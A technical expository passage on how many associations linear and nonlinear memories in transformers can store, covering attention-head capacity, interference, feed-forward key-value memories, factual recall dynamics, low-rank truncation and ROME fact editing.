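Barnfield and colleagues state that the constant 8 cannot be improved for the Hebbian sum, but they do not include a proof. Giorlandino and colleagues obtain the same constant by treating all the scores as independent Gaussians, and their simulations agree with it reasonably well.

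The best matrix raises each correct score just above the highest wrong score likely to occur. Rescaling the scores so that the wrong ones have a spread of 1 puts this level at √(2 log n). On the same scale, the Hebbian sum's correct scores average d/√n with a spread of 1, so it gives some pairs a much larger margin than they need and others too little.

Training raises the correct scores rather than lowering the wrong ones. Giorlandino and colleagues trained matrices with d = 150 at loads n log n/d² of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2. The wrong scores kept a Gaussian distribution throughout, while the correct scores moved into its upper tail. The correct scores varied little at the low load and much more above capacity, where the matrix could no longer satisfy every pair.

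### How far the formulas are off at real sizes

Both thresholds are limits for very large n and d, and trained matrices of ordinary size hold noticeably more pairs than the formula for the best matrix predicts. One reason is that √(2 log n) overestimates the highest of n Gaussian scores. For 1,000 candidates, it gives 3.7 standard deviations, but the average maximum is about 3.2. Giorlandino and colleagues tested dimensions from 24 to 512 and found that the capacity approaches its limit very slowly. The relative error shrinks about as fast as 1/log n.

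Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a more precise formula:

d² = n (2 log n − 3 log log n + smaller terms)

They derived the formula from a simpler model that replaces the outer products vⱼuᵢᵀ with independent random directions. To test it, they trained matrices with a very weak penalty on large weights and estimated the threshold as the load at which the weights grew largest. The fitted coefficient of log log n was −2.97, close to the predicted −3. The formula is only a rough guide because its smaller terms are unknown. Without them, it gives about 1,800 pairs for d = 128 instead of 1,160.

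For the Hebbian sum at this size, another correction works in the opposite direction. The heuristic ignores two contributions of size 1/√d, which together have a spread of about 0.12 when d = 128. The spread from all the other pairs is only 0.15 when n = 350. If the two contributions are included and all vectors have length 1, about two of the 122,000 comparisons should fail, so 350 pairs is probably slightly too many for perfect recall.

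The stores in Bietti and colleagues' experiments hold far fewer pairs than these limits allow. Two of them hold at most 65 pairs each and the position store holds 255, all in 128 dimensions. A full matrix therefore does not explain why the position store was weak at late positions.

### What changes the count

The capacity of a matrix of a given size varies widely with the embeddings, rank and recall criterion. The table applies the asymptotic formulas to d = 128.

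| Setting | Formula | Pairs at d = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal embeddings | n = d | 128 |
| Hebbian sum, top-1 | d² = 8n log n | 350 |
| Best matrix of rank 32, top-1 | n log n ≈ 0.31 d² | 770 |
| Best matrix of rank 64, top-1 | n log n ≈ 0.45 d² | 1,050 |
| Best matrix of full rank, top-1 | n log n = 0.5 d² | 1,160 |
| Correct score above the average of the top 1 per cent | n ≈ 0.12 d² | 2,000 |
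| Correct score above the average of the top 15 per cent | n ≈ 0.29 d² | 4,800 |

Orthogonal embeddings remove interference, but only d of them exist. The simplest example is one-hot embeddings, which have a single 1 and otherwise zeros. Nichani and colleagues point out that capacities far above d require embeddings that overlap. Random embeddings cause a little interference in every score, but they let the matrix hold about nine times as many pairs at d = 128.

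The formulas also assume that every input has its own output. If many inputs share an output, as when a model stores the country of every city, the capacity of a linear memory may be as low as d. The reason is easiest to see with only two outputs, v₁ and v₂. To choose between them for an input u, the matrix needs only the sign of

(v₁ − v₂)ᵀ W u

W affects how inputs are sorted only through the product (v₁ − v₂)ᵀW, which is a single vector of d numbers. The number of random inputs W can sort correctly therefore grows like d instead of d².

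A matrix of rank m = κd reduces every input to m numbers, as an attention head does. Nichani and colleagues showed that a random projection of the Hebbian sum still stores md pairs, up to logarithmic factors. Giorlandino and colleagues later found the exact limit for the decoupled problem. They report thresholds for n log n/d² of about 0.31, 0.46 and 0.50 at rank fractions κ of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, although their formula gives 0.45 at κ = 0.5.

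Halving the rank therefore reduces the capacity by only about a tenth. The loss is small because the capacity depends on the squares of the singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions. At capacity, the best full-rank matrix has the same distribution of singular values as a random matrix, and the best matrix of lower rank keeps only the largest of them. The capacity is half the fraction of the sum of squared singular values that is kept. Halving the rank removes the smaller half of the singular values, which contributes little to this sum.

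For limited rank, the proof is complete only for the decoupled problem. For the original problem, Giorlandino and colleagues prove that a matrix can reach these thresholds, but they do not prove that no matrix can exceed them. Training also becomes non-convex, so gradient descent might get stuck below the limit, but it did not in their experiments.

**Accepting a shortlist.** If later layers can refine the result, it may be enough for the correct partner to score near the top. Barnfield and colleagues require its score to exceed the average of the highest-scoring fraction r of competitors. Meeting this condition guarantees a place in the top fraction r, and it is easier to optimise than the rank itself. The logarithm then disappears and n can grow in proportion to d². The critical value of n/d² is

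1 / [(1 + κᵣ²) Φ(κᵣ) + κᵣ φ(κᵣ)]

where φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of a standard Gaussian, and κᵣ is the average of its top fraction r. For r = 0.15, κᵣ is about 1.55. Simulations with 400 and 600 dimensions closely matched the predicted transition.

The shortlist is long because it is a fixed percentage of the candidates: with 4,800 pairs, the top 15 per cent is about 720 items. The actual ranking is better than this, because a score above the average of the top 15 per cent is higher than about 94 per cent of the competitors. But the guarantee allows a vanishing fraction of the pairs to fail, and a model that has to output one token would still need another way to choose among the remaining candidates.

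**Unequal frequencies.** Requiring the matrix to retrieve every pair gives rare pairs the same importance as common ones. *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2024) instead studies how the error rate falls as the matrix and the amount of data grow, including when a few inputs are very common and most are rare. *A Tale of Tails* extends this model to training on synthetic data.

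Let the i-th most common input have frequency proportional to i^(−β), with β > 1. If a matrix retrieves the k most common inputs and gets all the others wrong, its error rate is the total frequency of the others, which is proportional to k^(−(β−1)). With k = 350, this is about 4 per cent for β = 1.5 and 0.2 per cent for β = 2. A matrix that is far too small to store all its pairs can therefore retrieve the correct output for most queries.

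In the model of Cabannes and colleagues, many inputs share each output, so k can grow only about as fast as d. The error rate then falls as d^(−(β−1)). According to *A Tale of Tails* (2024), no method based on random embeddings makes the error fall faster, and giving every input seen in training the same weight achieves this rate. Weighting by frequency puts extra weight on common inputs that the matrix would retrieve without it. This is also why Muon's more equal weights helped in the comparison of optimisers.

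The amount of data sets a separate limit. A sample of T examples contains only about T^(1/β) different inputs, so the error rate cannot fall faster than T^(−(β−1)/β), however large the matrix is. Synthetic data can add a third limit. If the model that generated it never produces the rarest items, then beyond a certain point neither more of this data nor a larger matrix reduces the error.

### What this means for attention heads

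In a residual stream with 768 dimensions, the formula for a full-rank matrix gives about 28,700 pairs. A head with 64 dimensions has a QK matrix of rank 64, so κ is 1/12, and the rank-limited formula gives n log n ≈ 0.135 d², or about 8,700 pairs. The head's query and key matrices together contain a sixth as many numbers as a full matrix, but they hold about 30 per cent as many pairs. But 8,700 is far below a vocabulary of 50,000, so one such head cannot store an arbitrary partner for every token.

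Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, asks what total key dimension D_K the heads of one layer need to select the right positions. D_K is the number of heads multiplied by the dimension of each. The layer must store E relations among n tokens, such as "attend from this token to that one". For every possible context, it must give a score above a fixed threshold to the related tokens that are present and to no others. This is stricter than top-1 retrieval, because the layer must also recognise when a token's partner is missing.

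Adler's lower bound comes from counting. The logarithm of the number of possible lists is roughly E log(n²/E), and the query and key matrices together contain 2d·D_K numbers. If each number carries a fixed amount of information, the layer can distinguish all the lists only if

D_K ≥ constant · (E/d) log(n²/E)

Adler also proves the bound without limiting precision, if the weights stay bounded and the scores of related and unrelated tokens differ by a fixed margin. If every token has one partner, E = n and the bound becomes D_K ≥ constant · (n/d) log n. Multiplying both sides by d gives the familiar requirement that the number of weights grow at least as fast as n log n.

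To show that this many key dimensions can be enough, Adler gives each target token a random signature of +1s and −1s. A token's key is its own signature, and its query is its partner's signature. Unrelated signatures have a small dot product if their length is a large enough multiple of log n. Because the embeddings overlap, each query also contains some of the signatures meant for other tokens, and this interference grows with the number of tokens a head handles. If n/d heads handle d tokens each, the total key dimension is of order (n/d) log n, which matches the lower bound. A single head would need about (n/d)² log n in the same construction.

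This version takes the highest score from any head instead of using softmax. With softmax, the construction needs another factor of log n, because the attention on the correct token has to exceed the combined attention on all the others.

In experiments with n = 64 to 512 tokens and d = 16 to 64 embedding dimensions, the smallest sufficient key dimension was close to 1.19 · (n log n)/d. The best number of heads increased with n/d, and at the smallest sufficient size each head had between 5 and 24 dimensions. Every token had just one partner, so the benefit of several heads did not come from attending to several targets at once.

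Part of this benefit arises simply because a single head's QK matrix is d by d, so key dimensions beyond d add nothing. With 256 tokens in 32 dimensions, Adler's fitted formula requires about 53 key dimensions, more than the 32 that one head can use. The top-1 formula gives only about 110 pairs for a 32-by-32 matrix. Several heads can hold more because each adds a separate matrix, and taking the maximum over heads keeps their interference from adding up.

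This explanation doesn't cover Adler's test with real embeddings. A full transformer layer had to learn an arbitrary successor for each of 6,144 common tokens and then find that successor among 16 positions. The test used frozen 768-dimensional embeddings from GPT-2. Layers with several heads approached perfect accuracy at a total key dimension of 512. With one head and a key dimension of 256 or more, some runs failed completely and the rest stayed near 81 per cent. Yet a single head with only 64 dimensions should hold 8,700 random pairs under the rank-limited formula, so the failure may reflect the geometry of GPT-2's embeddings or difficulties in training rather than a lack of capacity.

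These limits apply to arbitrary pairs. They don't apply to the induction head's matching store when every token can be a trigger, because its pairs then all follow the same rule, that each token matches itself. In a 64-dimensional head, a token matches itself with a score of about 1, while its overlaps with other tokens have a standard deviation of 1/8. The largest of 50,000 such overlaps is about 0.58, so a single head can usually find the right match in a vocabulary of that size, although it could store fewer than 10,000 unrelated pairs.

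## Interference when inputs and predictions overlap

A weight matrix can contribute to a wrong prediction even when it could store many more pairs, because its input in a running transformer is a sum of vectors and its output is added to the outputs of many other matrices.

### Several vectors in one input

Suppose that a matrix W receives x = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ and that only c₁ matters for its task. Since W is linear, the score of a candidate vⱼ is

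vⱼᵀ W x = vⱼᵀ W c₁ + vⱼᵀ W c₂ + … + vⱼᵀ W cₘ

As Bietti and colleagues point out, W therefore acts on each component separately and returns the sum of the results. It cannot treat a combination of components as a new item, because that requires a nonlinear layer.

How much harm an unwanted component does depends on whether W stores a pair for it. If not, the component adds a small random amount to each score. These amounts partly cancel, so the noise from m such components grows only as √m. But if W does store a pair, the component retrieves its own partner at full strength, and adding dimensions doesn't help. An unwanted component does no harm if it adds the same amount to every score in a softmax. For example, a vector that every position contains raises all of a query's attention scores equally.

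Attention scores have more terms because both sides are sums. After the first layer of the induction circuit, each position holds four vectors, so a score between two positions has 16 terms, and the matching store should respond to at most one of them. With 65 stored pairs in 128 dimensions and a single vector on each side, a wrong match typically scores about 0.14 above or below zero. With four independent random vectors on each side, the typical wrong score rises to about 0.35. The correct position scores about 1, and the highest of 255 wrong scores would come close to that. An equal-weight matching store could therefore have perfect recall and still misdirect attention in a long sequence. In 768 dimensions, the typical wrong score would fall to 0.11.

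Training can do better than equal weights, because averaging over many examples removes irrelevant components from what a matrix stores.

Early in training, however, gradient descent can also create full-strength interference. The spurious pairs that the first training step writes into the output store map a token a's mark, w₁(a), to a's output embedding. Once both heads attend sharply, the induction head reads from a position that holds both w_E(b) and w₁(a). The intended pair then raises the score of b, and the spurious pair raises the score of a. If the two pairs are equally strong, a and b receive the same score.

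Bietti and colleagues suggest that the spurious pairs may disappear once attention focuses on the correct tokens. This fits their gradient formula, because the model would then give token *a* too much probability, and correcting that error would reduce the coefficient that links *a*'s mark to *a*'s output embedding.

### Sharp and spread-out attention

An attention head mixes its inputs further, because its OV matrix in effect receives a weighted average over positions. When attention is sharp, this average is close to the contents of one position. If the head attends equally to T positions with different tokens, the OV matrix retrieves the partners of all T tokens, each with a score of 1/T. The right answer then scores no higher than the others, even though the matrix stores the pairs correctly.

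Random interference makes this worse. It partly cancels in the average, so it shrinks as 1/√T, but each token's score shrinks faster, as 1/T. With 65 pairs in 128 dimensions, the two are equal at about 50 tokens. Multiplying the OV matrix by a constant does not help because it scales both equally.

Spread-out attention in the first layer also weakens the marks that the second layer needs. Wang and Sato derive the resulting scores for their relative-position circuit with all multipliers equal to 1. For example, a 64-token context might end in a, with the only earlier a at position 19, followed by b at position 20. By their formulas, the mark of a at position 20 has a coefficient of 0.125 instead of 1, and every later position carries a weaker copy. The induction head then gives position 20 about 1.7 per cent of its attention, compared with 1.6 per cent under uniform attention, so the circuit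 hardly affects the prediction. With large multipliers, nearly all of the attention goes to position 20.

### Correct tables, wrong combinations

A head can produce the wrong output even when recall in both of its matrices is perfectly sharp, as in the error one-layer models make with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay".

Let A(in) and A(at) be the attention that "keep" receives from "in" and from "at", and let M and B be the scores that the OV matrix gives to "mind" and "bay" when the head attends fully to "keep". The head then adds:

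| Current token | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | A(in) · M | A(in) · B |
| at | A(at) · M | A(at) · B |

If both attention weights are 0.5 and both scores are 4, all four entries are 2, so the head raises "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" as much as the real phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay".

The head changes the score of "mind" relative to "bay" by A(in) · (M − B) after "in" and by A(at) · (M − B) after "at". Attention weights are never negative, so these two changes cannot have opposite signs. The head therefore cannot favour "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at", whatever values it uses and however many dimensions it has.

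A second head would fix this, since one head could attend from "in" and raise "mind" while the other attended from "at" and raised "bay". The global bigrams can also help, because "in mind" is probably more common than "in bay" in any text. They can rank "mind" above "bay" after "in", while the head raises both above the rest of the vocabulary. This works only if the preference does not depend on "keep". The size of the head's contribution also varies with the context, because any other token with a high attention score reduces the attention on "keep".

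The induction circuit avoids the error because its OV matrix only has to copy whatever token the head attends to.

### When the context disagrees with the global bigrams

The induction head's scores also compete with those of the linear feed-forward layer W_F, which stores the global bigrams. After the current token q, W_F gives each token v a score of log π(v | q), the logarithm of its global bigram probability. Wang and Sato add this to the induction head's score, again for large multipliers on both key matrices and a context that doesn't begin with q:

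score(v) ≈ log π(v | q) + τ · f(v) / Σᵥ′ f(v′)

As before, τ is the multiplier on the output store and f(v) counts how often v has followed q in the context, so the fraction is v's share of the continuations of q. After softmax, the probability of v is proportional to π(v | q) · exp(τ · share), so the induction head can multiply a token's global odds by at most e^τ.

Let g be the most common successor of q in the training data, and suppose that g has not followed q in this context. A token b from the context beats g only if

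τ · share(b) > log(π(g | q) / π(b | q))

For example, let π(g | q) = 0.4 and π(b | q) = 0.01, so that the right-hand side is log 40, or about 3.7. With τ = 5, the outcome depends on what else has followed q:

| Continuations of q in the context | Score of b | Score of g | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always b | −4.6 + 5 = 0.4 | −0.9 | b |
| Half b, half another rare token | −4.6 + 2.5 = −2.1 | −0.9 | g |

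With τ = 1, as in the original construction, b would lose even if it were the only continuation. Wang and Sato introduce the multiplier for this reason.

If b never followed q in the training data, log π(b | q) is minus infinity and no context could make the model predict b. Wang and Sato therefore replace zero probabilities with a small constant ε. If ε is one in a million, b's score starts at −13.8, and τ has to exceed 12.9 for b to score higher than the same g. They also describe global knowledge as purely suppressive, since log π is never positive. This description depends mostly on the choice of zero point, because softmax uses only the differences between scores, and global knowledge still raises a common successor's score relative to a rare one's.

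The formula depends on b's share of the tokens that have followed q, not on its count. If only b has followed q, a single "q b" therefore has the same effect as 50.

A more serious problem arises in the trigger task when the triggers vary between sequences. An earlier "q b" may mean that q is a trigger, so b will certainly follow it again, or it may be an ordinary bigram. A rare b is better evidence that q is a trigger. Suppose q has a 10 per cent chance of being a trigger and each trigger's successor is drawn uniformly from 65 characters. The table compares the additive formula at τ = 5 with the best prediction after one earlier "q b", calculated using Bayes' rule.

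| Global probability of b after q | Best probability for b | Additive formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 98% |

The additive formula gives the context the most weight in the cases where the context is least reliable. A trained model seems to handle these cases better. Bietti and colleagues observed that their model often predicted the induction head's token, unless that token was already among the top global predictions, in which case it tended to follow the global bigrams. This may be because W_F also learns to use the induction head's output, as mentioned earlier. A linear W_F could do this only roughly, because it responds to q and b separately and cannot detect that the pair is unusual. If the triggers are fixed, the conflict disappears because W_F can leave them out of its sum.

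### The test with conflicting capitals

Wang and Sato's test with capitals and countries provides some evidence for the formula. The two competing partners of each capital had never followed it in training, so both have the same global score. The formula therefore predicts the switch that occurred when their counts were nearly equal.

The model was more likely to give an answer from training when the two counts were equal or when one of them was close to its maximum. The formula explains only the first case, where each partner gets just τ/2 and is less likely to beat the global answer. In the second case, one partner has nearly the whole share, so the context should have its strongest effect.

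The test also mainly measures competition between two pairs from the context. A stronger test of the log π term would vary how often the competing word followed the capital in training.

### Removing parts of the feed-forward weights

If feed-forward layers store the global associations, weakening these layers should favour answers from the context. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) tested this with a noisy version of the trigger task. The token after the trigger still varied between sequences, but half of the time a fixed filler token replaced it, much as "the" often follows "to" regardless of topic.

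The trained two-layer transformer gave the filler a probability of about 0.5, which matches the data. When Chen and colleagues removed the second feed-forward layer, the model gave the correct successor a probability of about 0.98. The induction head had learned to attend to the correct successor and not to earlier fillers, so the remaining model hardly ever predicted the filler. During training, the model learned to predict the filler first.

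The model learns the filler early for the same reason that it learns global bigrams before induction. Chen and colleagues quantify the difference in a simplified one-layer model with vocabulary size N. The feed-forward layer stores the filler as a single outer product, w_U(filler) w_E(q)ᵀ, and the number of sequences it needs grows only like log N, whereas the attention layer needs a number proportional to N.

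Researchers usually remove less than a whole layer. LASER, which Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces a weight matrix with a low-rank approximation that keeps only its largest singular components. They found that this could improve performance on reasoning benchmarks, especially when applied to later feed-forward layers, and that it often worked best with less than a fifth of the full rank.

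It isn't obvious why LASER should remove a common association. In the simplified model above, the filler's outer product is the largest component of the feed-forward matrix, so the method would keep it. Chen and colleagues offer a clearer explanation for a model without feed-forward layers, where one matrix has to store both the correct successors and the filler.

Take two input tokens, each with its own correct output, and a filler that follows either of them 30 per cent of the time. With orthonormal embeddings, suppose that training has reached these scores:

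| Output | Full matrix | Smaller component removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 3.62 | 5.00 |
| Other token's output | −6.38 | −5.00 |
| Filler | 2.77 | 0 |
| Probability of the correct output | 70% | 99% |

The matrix has two singular components, with singular values of 10 and 4.8. The larger component distinguishes the two inputs, while the smaller one raises the filler's score equally for both. Removing the smaller component leaves the filler with a score of zero. As training continues, the larger component keeps growing because the output of one input never occurs with the other, and the truncated matrix gives the correct output an ever higher probability. Chen and colleagues prove that the filler's probability in the truncated matrix falls as 1/√t with training time t, even though the full matrix still predicts the filler at the right rate.

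Chen and colleagues then applied LASER to the feed-forward layers of Pythia-1B, an open language model. For the prompt "Madrid is located in", the probability of "the" fell from 0.499 to 0.027, and that of "Spain" rose from 0.079 to 0.300. This is a weak test of context against global knowledge, because "Spain" does not appear in the prompt and must come from the weights. Predicting "the" is not an error either, since the full model continued with "the north of Spain". Chen and colleagues note that the full model also produces "Spain" when given a better prompt, "Madrid is located in the country of".

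Sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to" are a better test, because the answer, "Mary", is in the context. Across a set of 100 sentences of this type, the correct name was on average 2.3 times as likely as "the" in a checkpoint from 14,000 training steps. LASER increased this ratio to 12.3. As in the small model, the generic answer came first, with Pythia-1B predicting "the" from about step 10 and beginning to prefer the correct name only after about step 2,000.

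The results on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, were mixed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after truncation, by the number of worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 → 66.1 | 72.2 → 74.4 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 82.7 → 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 → 46.1 | 50.0 → 50.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 56.0 → 53.8 |
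| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 → 73.6 | 74.7 → 75.6 | 78.5 → 77.7 | 79.7 → 77.0 |

Truncation improved all three models' performance when the prompt had one or two examples and reduced it when the prompt had four or eight. Chen and colleagues suggest the gains may come from removing spurious associations. The losses suggest that the removed components also contain useful information, and that losing it outweighs the benefit once the prompt has enough examples to guide the answer.

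## Feed-forward layers as nonlinear memories

Bietti and colleagues place the global bigrams in the matrix W_F, which is a linear feed-forward layer. Ordinary feed-forward layers multiply their input by one matrix, apply a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiply by a second matrix. The nonlinear step lets them store associations that no single matrix can.

### What a linear store cannot do

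A matrix maps a combination such as u₁ + u₂ to the sum of its outputs for u₁ and u₂, so it cannot store a separate output for the combination. This limits its ability to store facts, because the answer to a factual question usually depends on both a subject and a relation.

For example, suppose Anna comes from Paris and works in Rome, while Ben comes from Rome and works in Paris. The input is a person's embedding plus an embedding for "birthplace" or "workplace". Let D be the score of Paris minus the score of Rome. In a linear store, D is one number for the person plus one number for the relation, so

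D(Anna, birthplace) + D(Ben, workplace) = D(Anna, workplace) + D(Ben, birthplace)

Correct answers would make the left side positive and the right side negative, so no matrix can store all four facts, however many dimensions it has.

A hidden neuron can separate the combinations. If the embeddings are orthonormal, it can add the input's dot products with "Anna" and "birthplace", subtract 1, and apply the usual nonlinear function, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

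| Input | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Anna + birthplace | 1 | 1 |
| Anna + workplace | 0 | 0 |
| Ben + birthplace | 0 | 0 |
| Ben + workplace | −1 | 0 |

ReLU changes only one of the four values, but the neuron now responds to a single combination, and the second matrix can attach any output to it. Four such neurons store all four facts. This method is wasteful because it uses a separate neuron, with 2d weights, for each fact.

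### Neurons as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that trained layers work somewhat like this. Without bias terms, the output of a feed-forward layer with m neurons is

FF(x) = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

where f is the nonlinear function, the key kᵢ is the i-th row of the first matrix, and the value vᵢ is the i-th column of the second. Each key detects a pattern in the input, and its value is what the layer adds to the residual stream when the pattern is present. With softmax in place of f, the formula would describe attention over a fixed list of keys and values.

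The formula holds for every two-layer network, even an untrained one, so evidence that feed-forward layers act as memories has to come from what the keys and values contain. Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled 160 keys and, for each, collected the 25 text fragments from the training data that activated it most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in every key's fragments. For instance, one key in layer 13 responded to fragments ending in a time range. The patterns in layers 1 to 9 were mostly shallow, such as a shared last word, while those in later layers were more often about a topic.

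The evidence for the values is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the output embeddings to find the token it favours most, then checked whether this was the next token in the fragment that activated the corresponding key most strongly. The two tokens almost never matched in the first ten layers, and matched in up to 3.5 per cent of cases in later layers. The rate expected by chance is 0.0004 per cent, so the link is real, but the test found no match for most neurons. Values in early layers may provide information to later layers instead of directly favouring an output token.

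A typical input also activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the whole layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron. A typical prediction comes from hundreds of neurons together, but individual neurons may still be useful units to study. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares them with the features extracted by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a model's activations into interpretable parts.

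Wang and Sato describe W_F as a key-value memory too, with a token as the key and its bigram log-probabilities as the value. It only loosely resembles the memory Geva and colleagues describe, because W_F pairs known token embeddings, while their keys and values are learned rows and columns that have to be interpreted after training. Without the nonlinearity f, the formula of Geva and colleagues would reduce to the matrix Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ, which has one outer product per neuron and all the limits of a linear store.

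### Suppressing interference with powers

Nichani and colleagues show how a layer can store many more pairs than it has neurons. Let e_x be the embedding of input x and u_f(x) the output embedding of its partner. They choose the keys wᵢ at random and set each value to

vᵢ = (1/m) Σₓ u_f(x) hₖ(wᵢ · e_x)

where hₖ is the k-th Hermite polynomial, a polynomial of degree k. Every value therefore contains a little of every output. Hermite polynomials have the property that, averaged over random w, the product of hₖ(w · e_x′) and f(w · e_x) is proportional to the k-th power of e_x · e_x′. With enough neurons, the layer's output is therefore approximately a multiple of

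Σₓ′ u_f(x′) (e_x · e_x′)ᵏ

For k = 1, this is the Hebbian sum applied to e_x. For larger k, the stored pair that matches the input still has a coefficient of 1, but the small overlaps with the other pairs shrink rapidly. With 10,000 pairs in 128 dimensions, far more than a 128-by-128 matrix can hold, the other pairs typically shift a wrong candidate's score by about 0.78 when k = 1, but by about 0.02 when k = 3 and the number of neurons is unlimited. Polynomial Hopfield networks use the same idea.

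A finite layer only approximates the average over random keys. For N pairs, the proof bounds the variance of the correct answer's margin, up to constants that depend on k, by

1/d + N/dᵏ + N/(m d)

The first term is small in high dimensions, and a larger k removes the second. The third is small only when m·d exceeds N, up to logarithmic factors. The capacity therefore grows with width times dimension, so a model can store more by adding neurons without changing its embeddings. The constants grow exponentially with k, so raising k is useful only up to a point.

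The full proof linearises the network and replaces ReLU with a polynomial, but ordinary ReLU layers behaved similarly in experiments. When Nichani and colleagues trained them to map every input to its own output, the required m·d grew in proportion to N log N. With only 32 possible outputs, it grew in proportion to N, so sharing outputs did not reduce capacity as it can in a linear store.

The nonlinear layer can respond to combinations, and its size isn't tied to d², but it does not store many more pairs per parameter. As with attention heads, the limit follows from a counting argument, since any memory needs about N log M bits to specify one of M answers for each of N inputs.

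### Facts in attention or in the feed-forward layer

To study factual recall, Nichani and colleagues built a task from S subjects and R relations. Each sequence contains one subject and one relation at random positions among noise tokens, followed by an end token. A model with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer must then give the answer, such as "Paris" for "capital … France". No two relations share a possible answer.

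This assumption makes it possible to solve the task with attention alone. One head reads "France", and its OV matrix raises the scores of all answers about France. Another head reads "capital", and its OV matrix raises the scores of all capitals. Only Paris receives both contributions. In the proof, interference changes each contribution by at most 0.2, so the right answer scores at least 1.6 and every other answer at most 1.4. The method would fail for Anna and Ben, because Paris and Rome are both on every list.

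In the other solution, attention passes on the sum of the subject and relation embeddings, and the feed-forward layer stores a separate answer for each combination. Its output is approximately proportional to

Σ u_answer(s′, r′) · (s · s′)ᵖ · (r · r′)ᵏ

where the sum runs over all stored facts, and s and r are the embeddings of the current subject and relation, projected onto separate halves of the space. A stored fact contributes fully only if both its subject and its relation match. "France, president" contributes almost nothing to a question about the capital of France, because the overlap between the relations is close to zero. The proof of this part does not need the relations to have separate answers.

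Either part can hold all S·R facts if it has enough parameters, again ignoring logarithmic factors. In trained models of many shapes, the number of facts learned with at least 99 per cent accuracy grew in proportion to the total number of parameters. On a set of 1,024 facts, a larger feed-forward layer could make up for smaller attention matrices, and vice versa. Attention still needed a minimum size to pick out the subject and relation from the noise. Models that behave the same way may therefore store the facts in very different places.

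### Learning the relation before the subject

During training, the model learns what kind of answer a question needs before it learns which answer is right. Nichani and colleagues prove this for a simplified attention layer without softmax, with orthogonal embeddings and many more subjects than relations. Each relation then appears in more training examples than each subject, so the weights for relations grow first. For a while, the model answers a question about the capital of France with the capital of a random country. They call this the hallucination stage.

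In an experiment with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 possible answers per relation, the loss started near log 32, the value for guessing among all 32 answers. It stayed for some time near log 8, the value for guessing among the answers to the right relation, before falling to zero. The theorem requires at least 128 subjects for this setup, so the stage also occurs outside the conditions of the proof. A softmax head with random embeddings went through a similar stage.

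The optimiser affects how long the stage lasts. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, October 2026) analyses the same task with a different answer for every combination of subject and relation. In its simplified model, the probability of the correct answer is the product of a subject part and a relation part, so one can time the two separately. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the subject part takes about √(S/R) times as long as the relation part, ignoring logarithmic factors, or twice as long with 64 subjects and 16 relations. Under the corresponding limit of Muon, the ratio is close to 1, because Muon gives the subject and relation parts of the OV matrix's gradient equal strength. Muon also slows down less as the model becomes accurate. The time needed to reach an error rate δ grows roughly as 1/δ under gradient descent but only logarithmically under Muon.

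Li and colleagues studied a limit of Adam that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. Some embeddings produced no delay, others produced a long one, and in some cases the model learned the subject first.

A test on text partly supported this. Li and colleagues trained a 35-million-parameter Pythia model on questions about six attributes of 8,192 fictional people. With stochastic gradient descent, errors about the person fell little before step 10,000. They fell much earlier with Muon, which was also faster than AdamW. But with all three optimisers, errors about the person were far more common than errors about the relation, so Muon did not remove the imbalance. All three reached similar accuracy after step 30,000. Li and colleagues also cite work in which learning everything at an equal pace made a model worse at finding structure shared between tasks.

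### Writing a fact with one outer product

If a feed-forward layer is a memory, it should be possible to write a new pair into it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They treat the layer's second matrix, W, as a linear associative memory. Each key is the whole vector of hidden activations that W takes as input, whereas Geva and colleagues give each neuron its own key.

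Suppose the edit should make the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. The key k* is the hidden vector at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over several preceding texts. The value v* is not simply the embedding of "Paris". Meng and colleagues search for a vector that makes the rest of the model predict "Paris" when the layer outputs it, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". They then replace W with

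Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − W k*) / ((C⁻¹k*) · k*)

The change is a single outer product, and multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*. Meng and colleagues estimate C, the sum of kkᵀ over the keys already in use, from Wikipedia text. Of all matrices that map k* to v*, Ŵ fits the existing pairs best in the least-squares sense.

A two-dimensional example shows what C does. Let k* = (1, 1), and let the existing keys vary far more in the first dimension than in the second, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The output for the key (1, 0) then changes by about 1 per cent of v* − W k*, while the output for (0, 1), a direction in which existing keys vary little, changes by about 99 per cent. If C were the identity, both would change by 50 per cent.

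Meng and colleagues tested single edits on CounterFact, a set of false statements. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, gave the desired answer a higher probability than the alternative. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the desired answer is the original one.

| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
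| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
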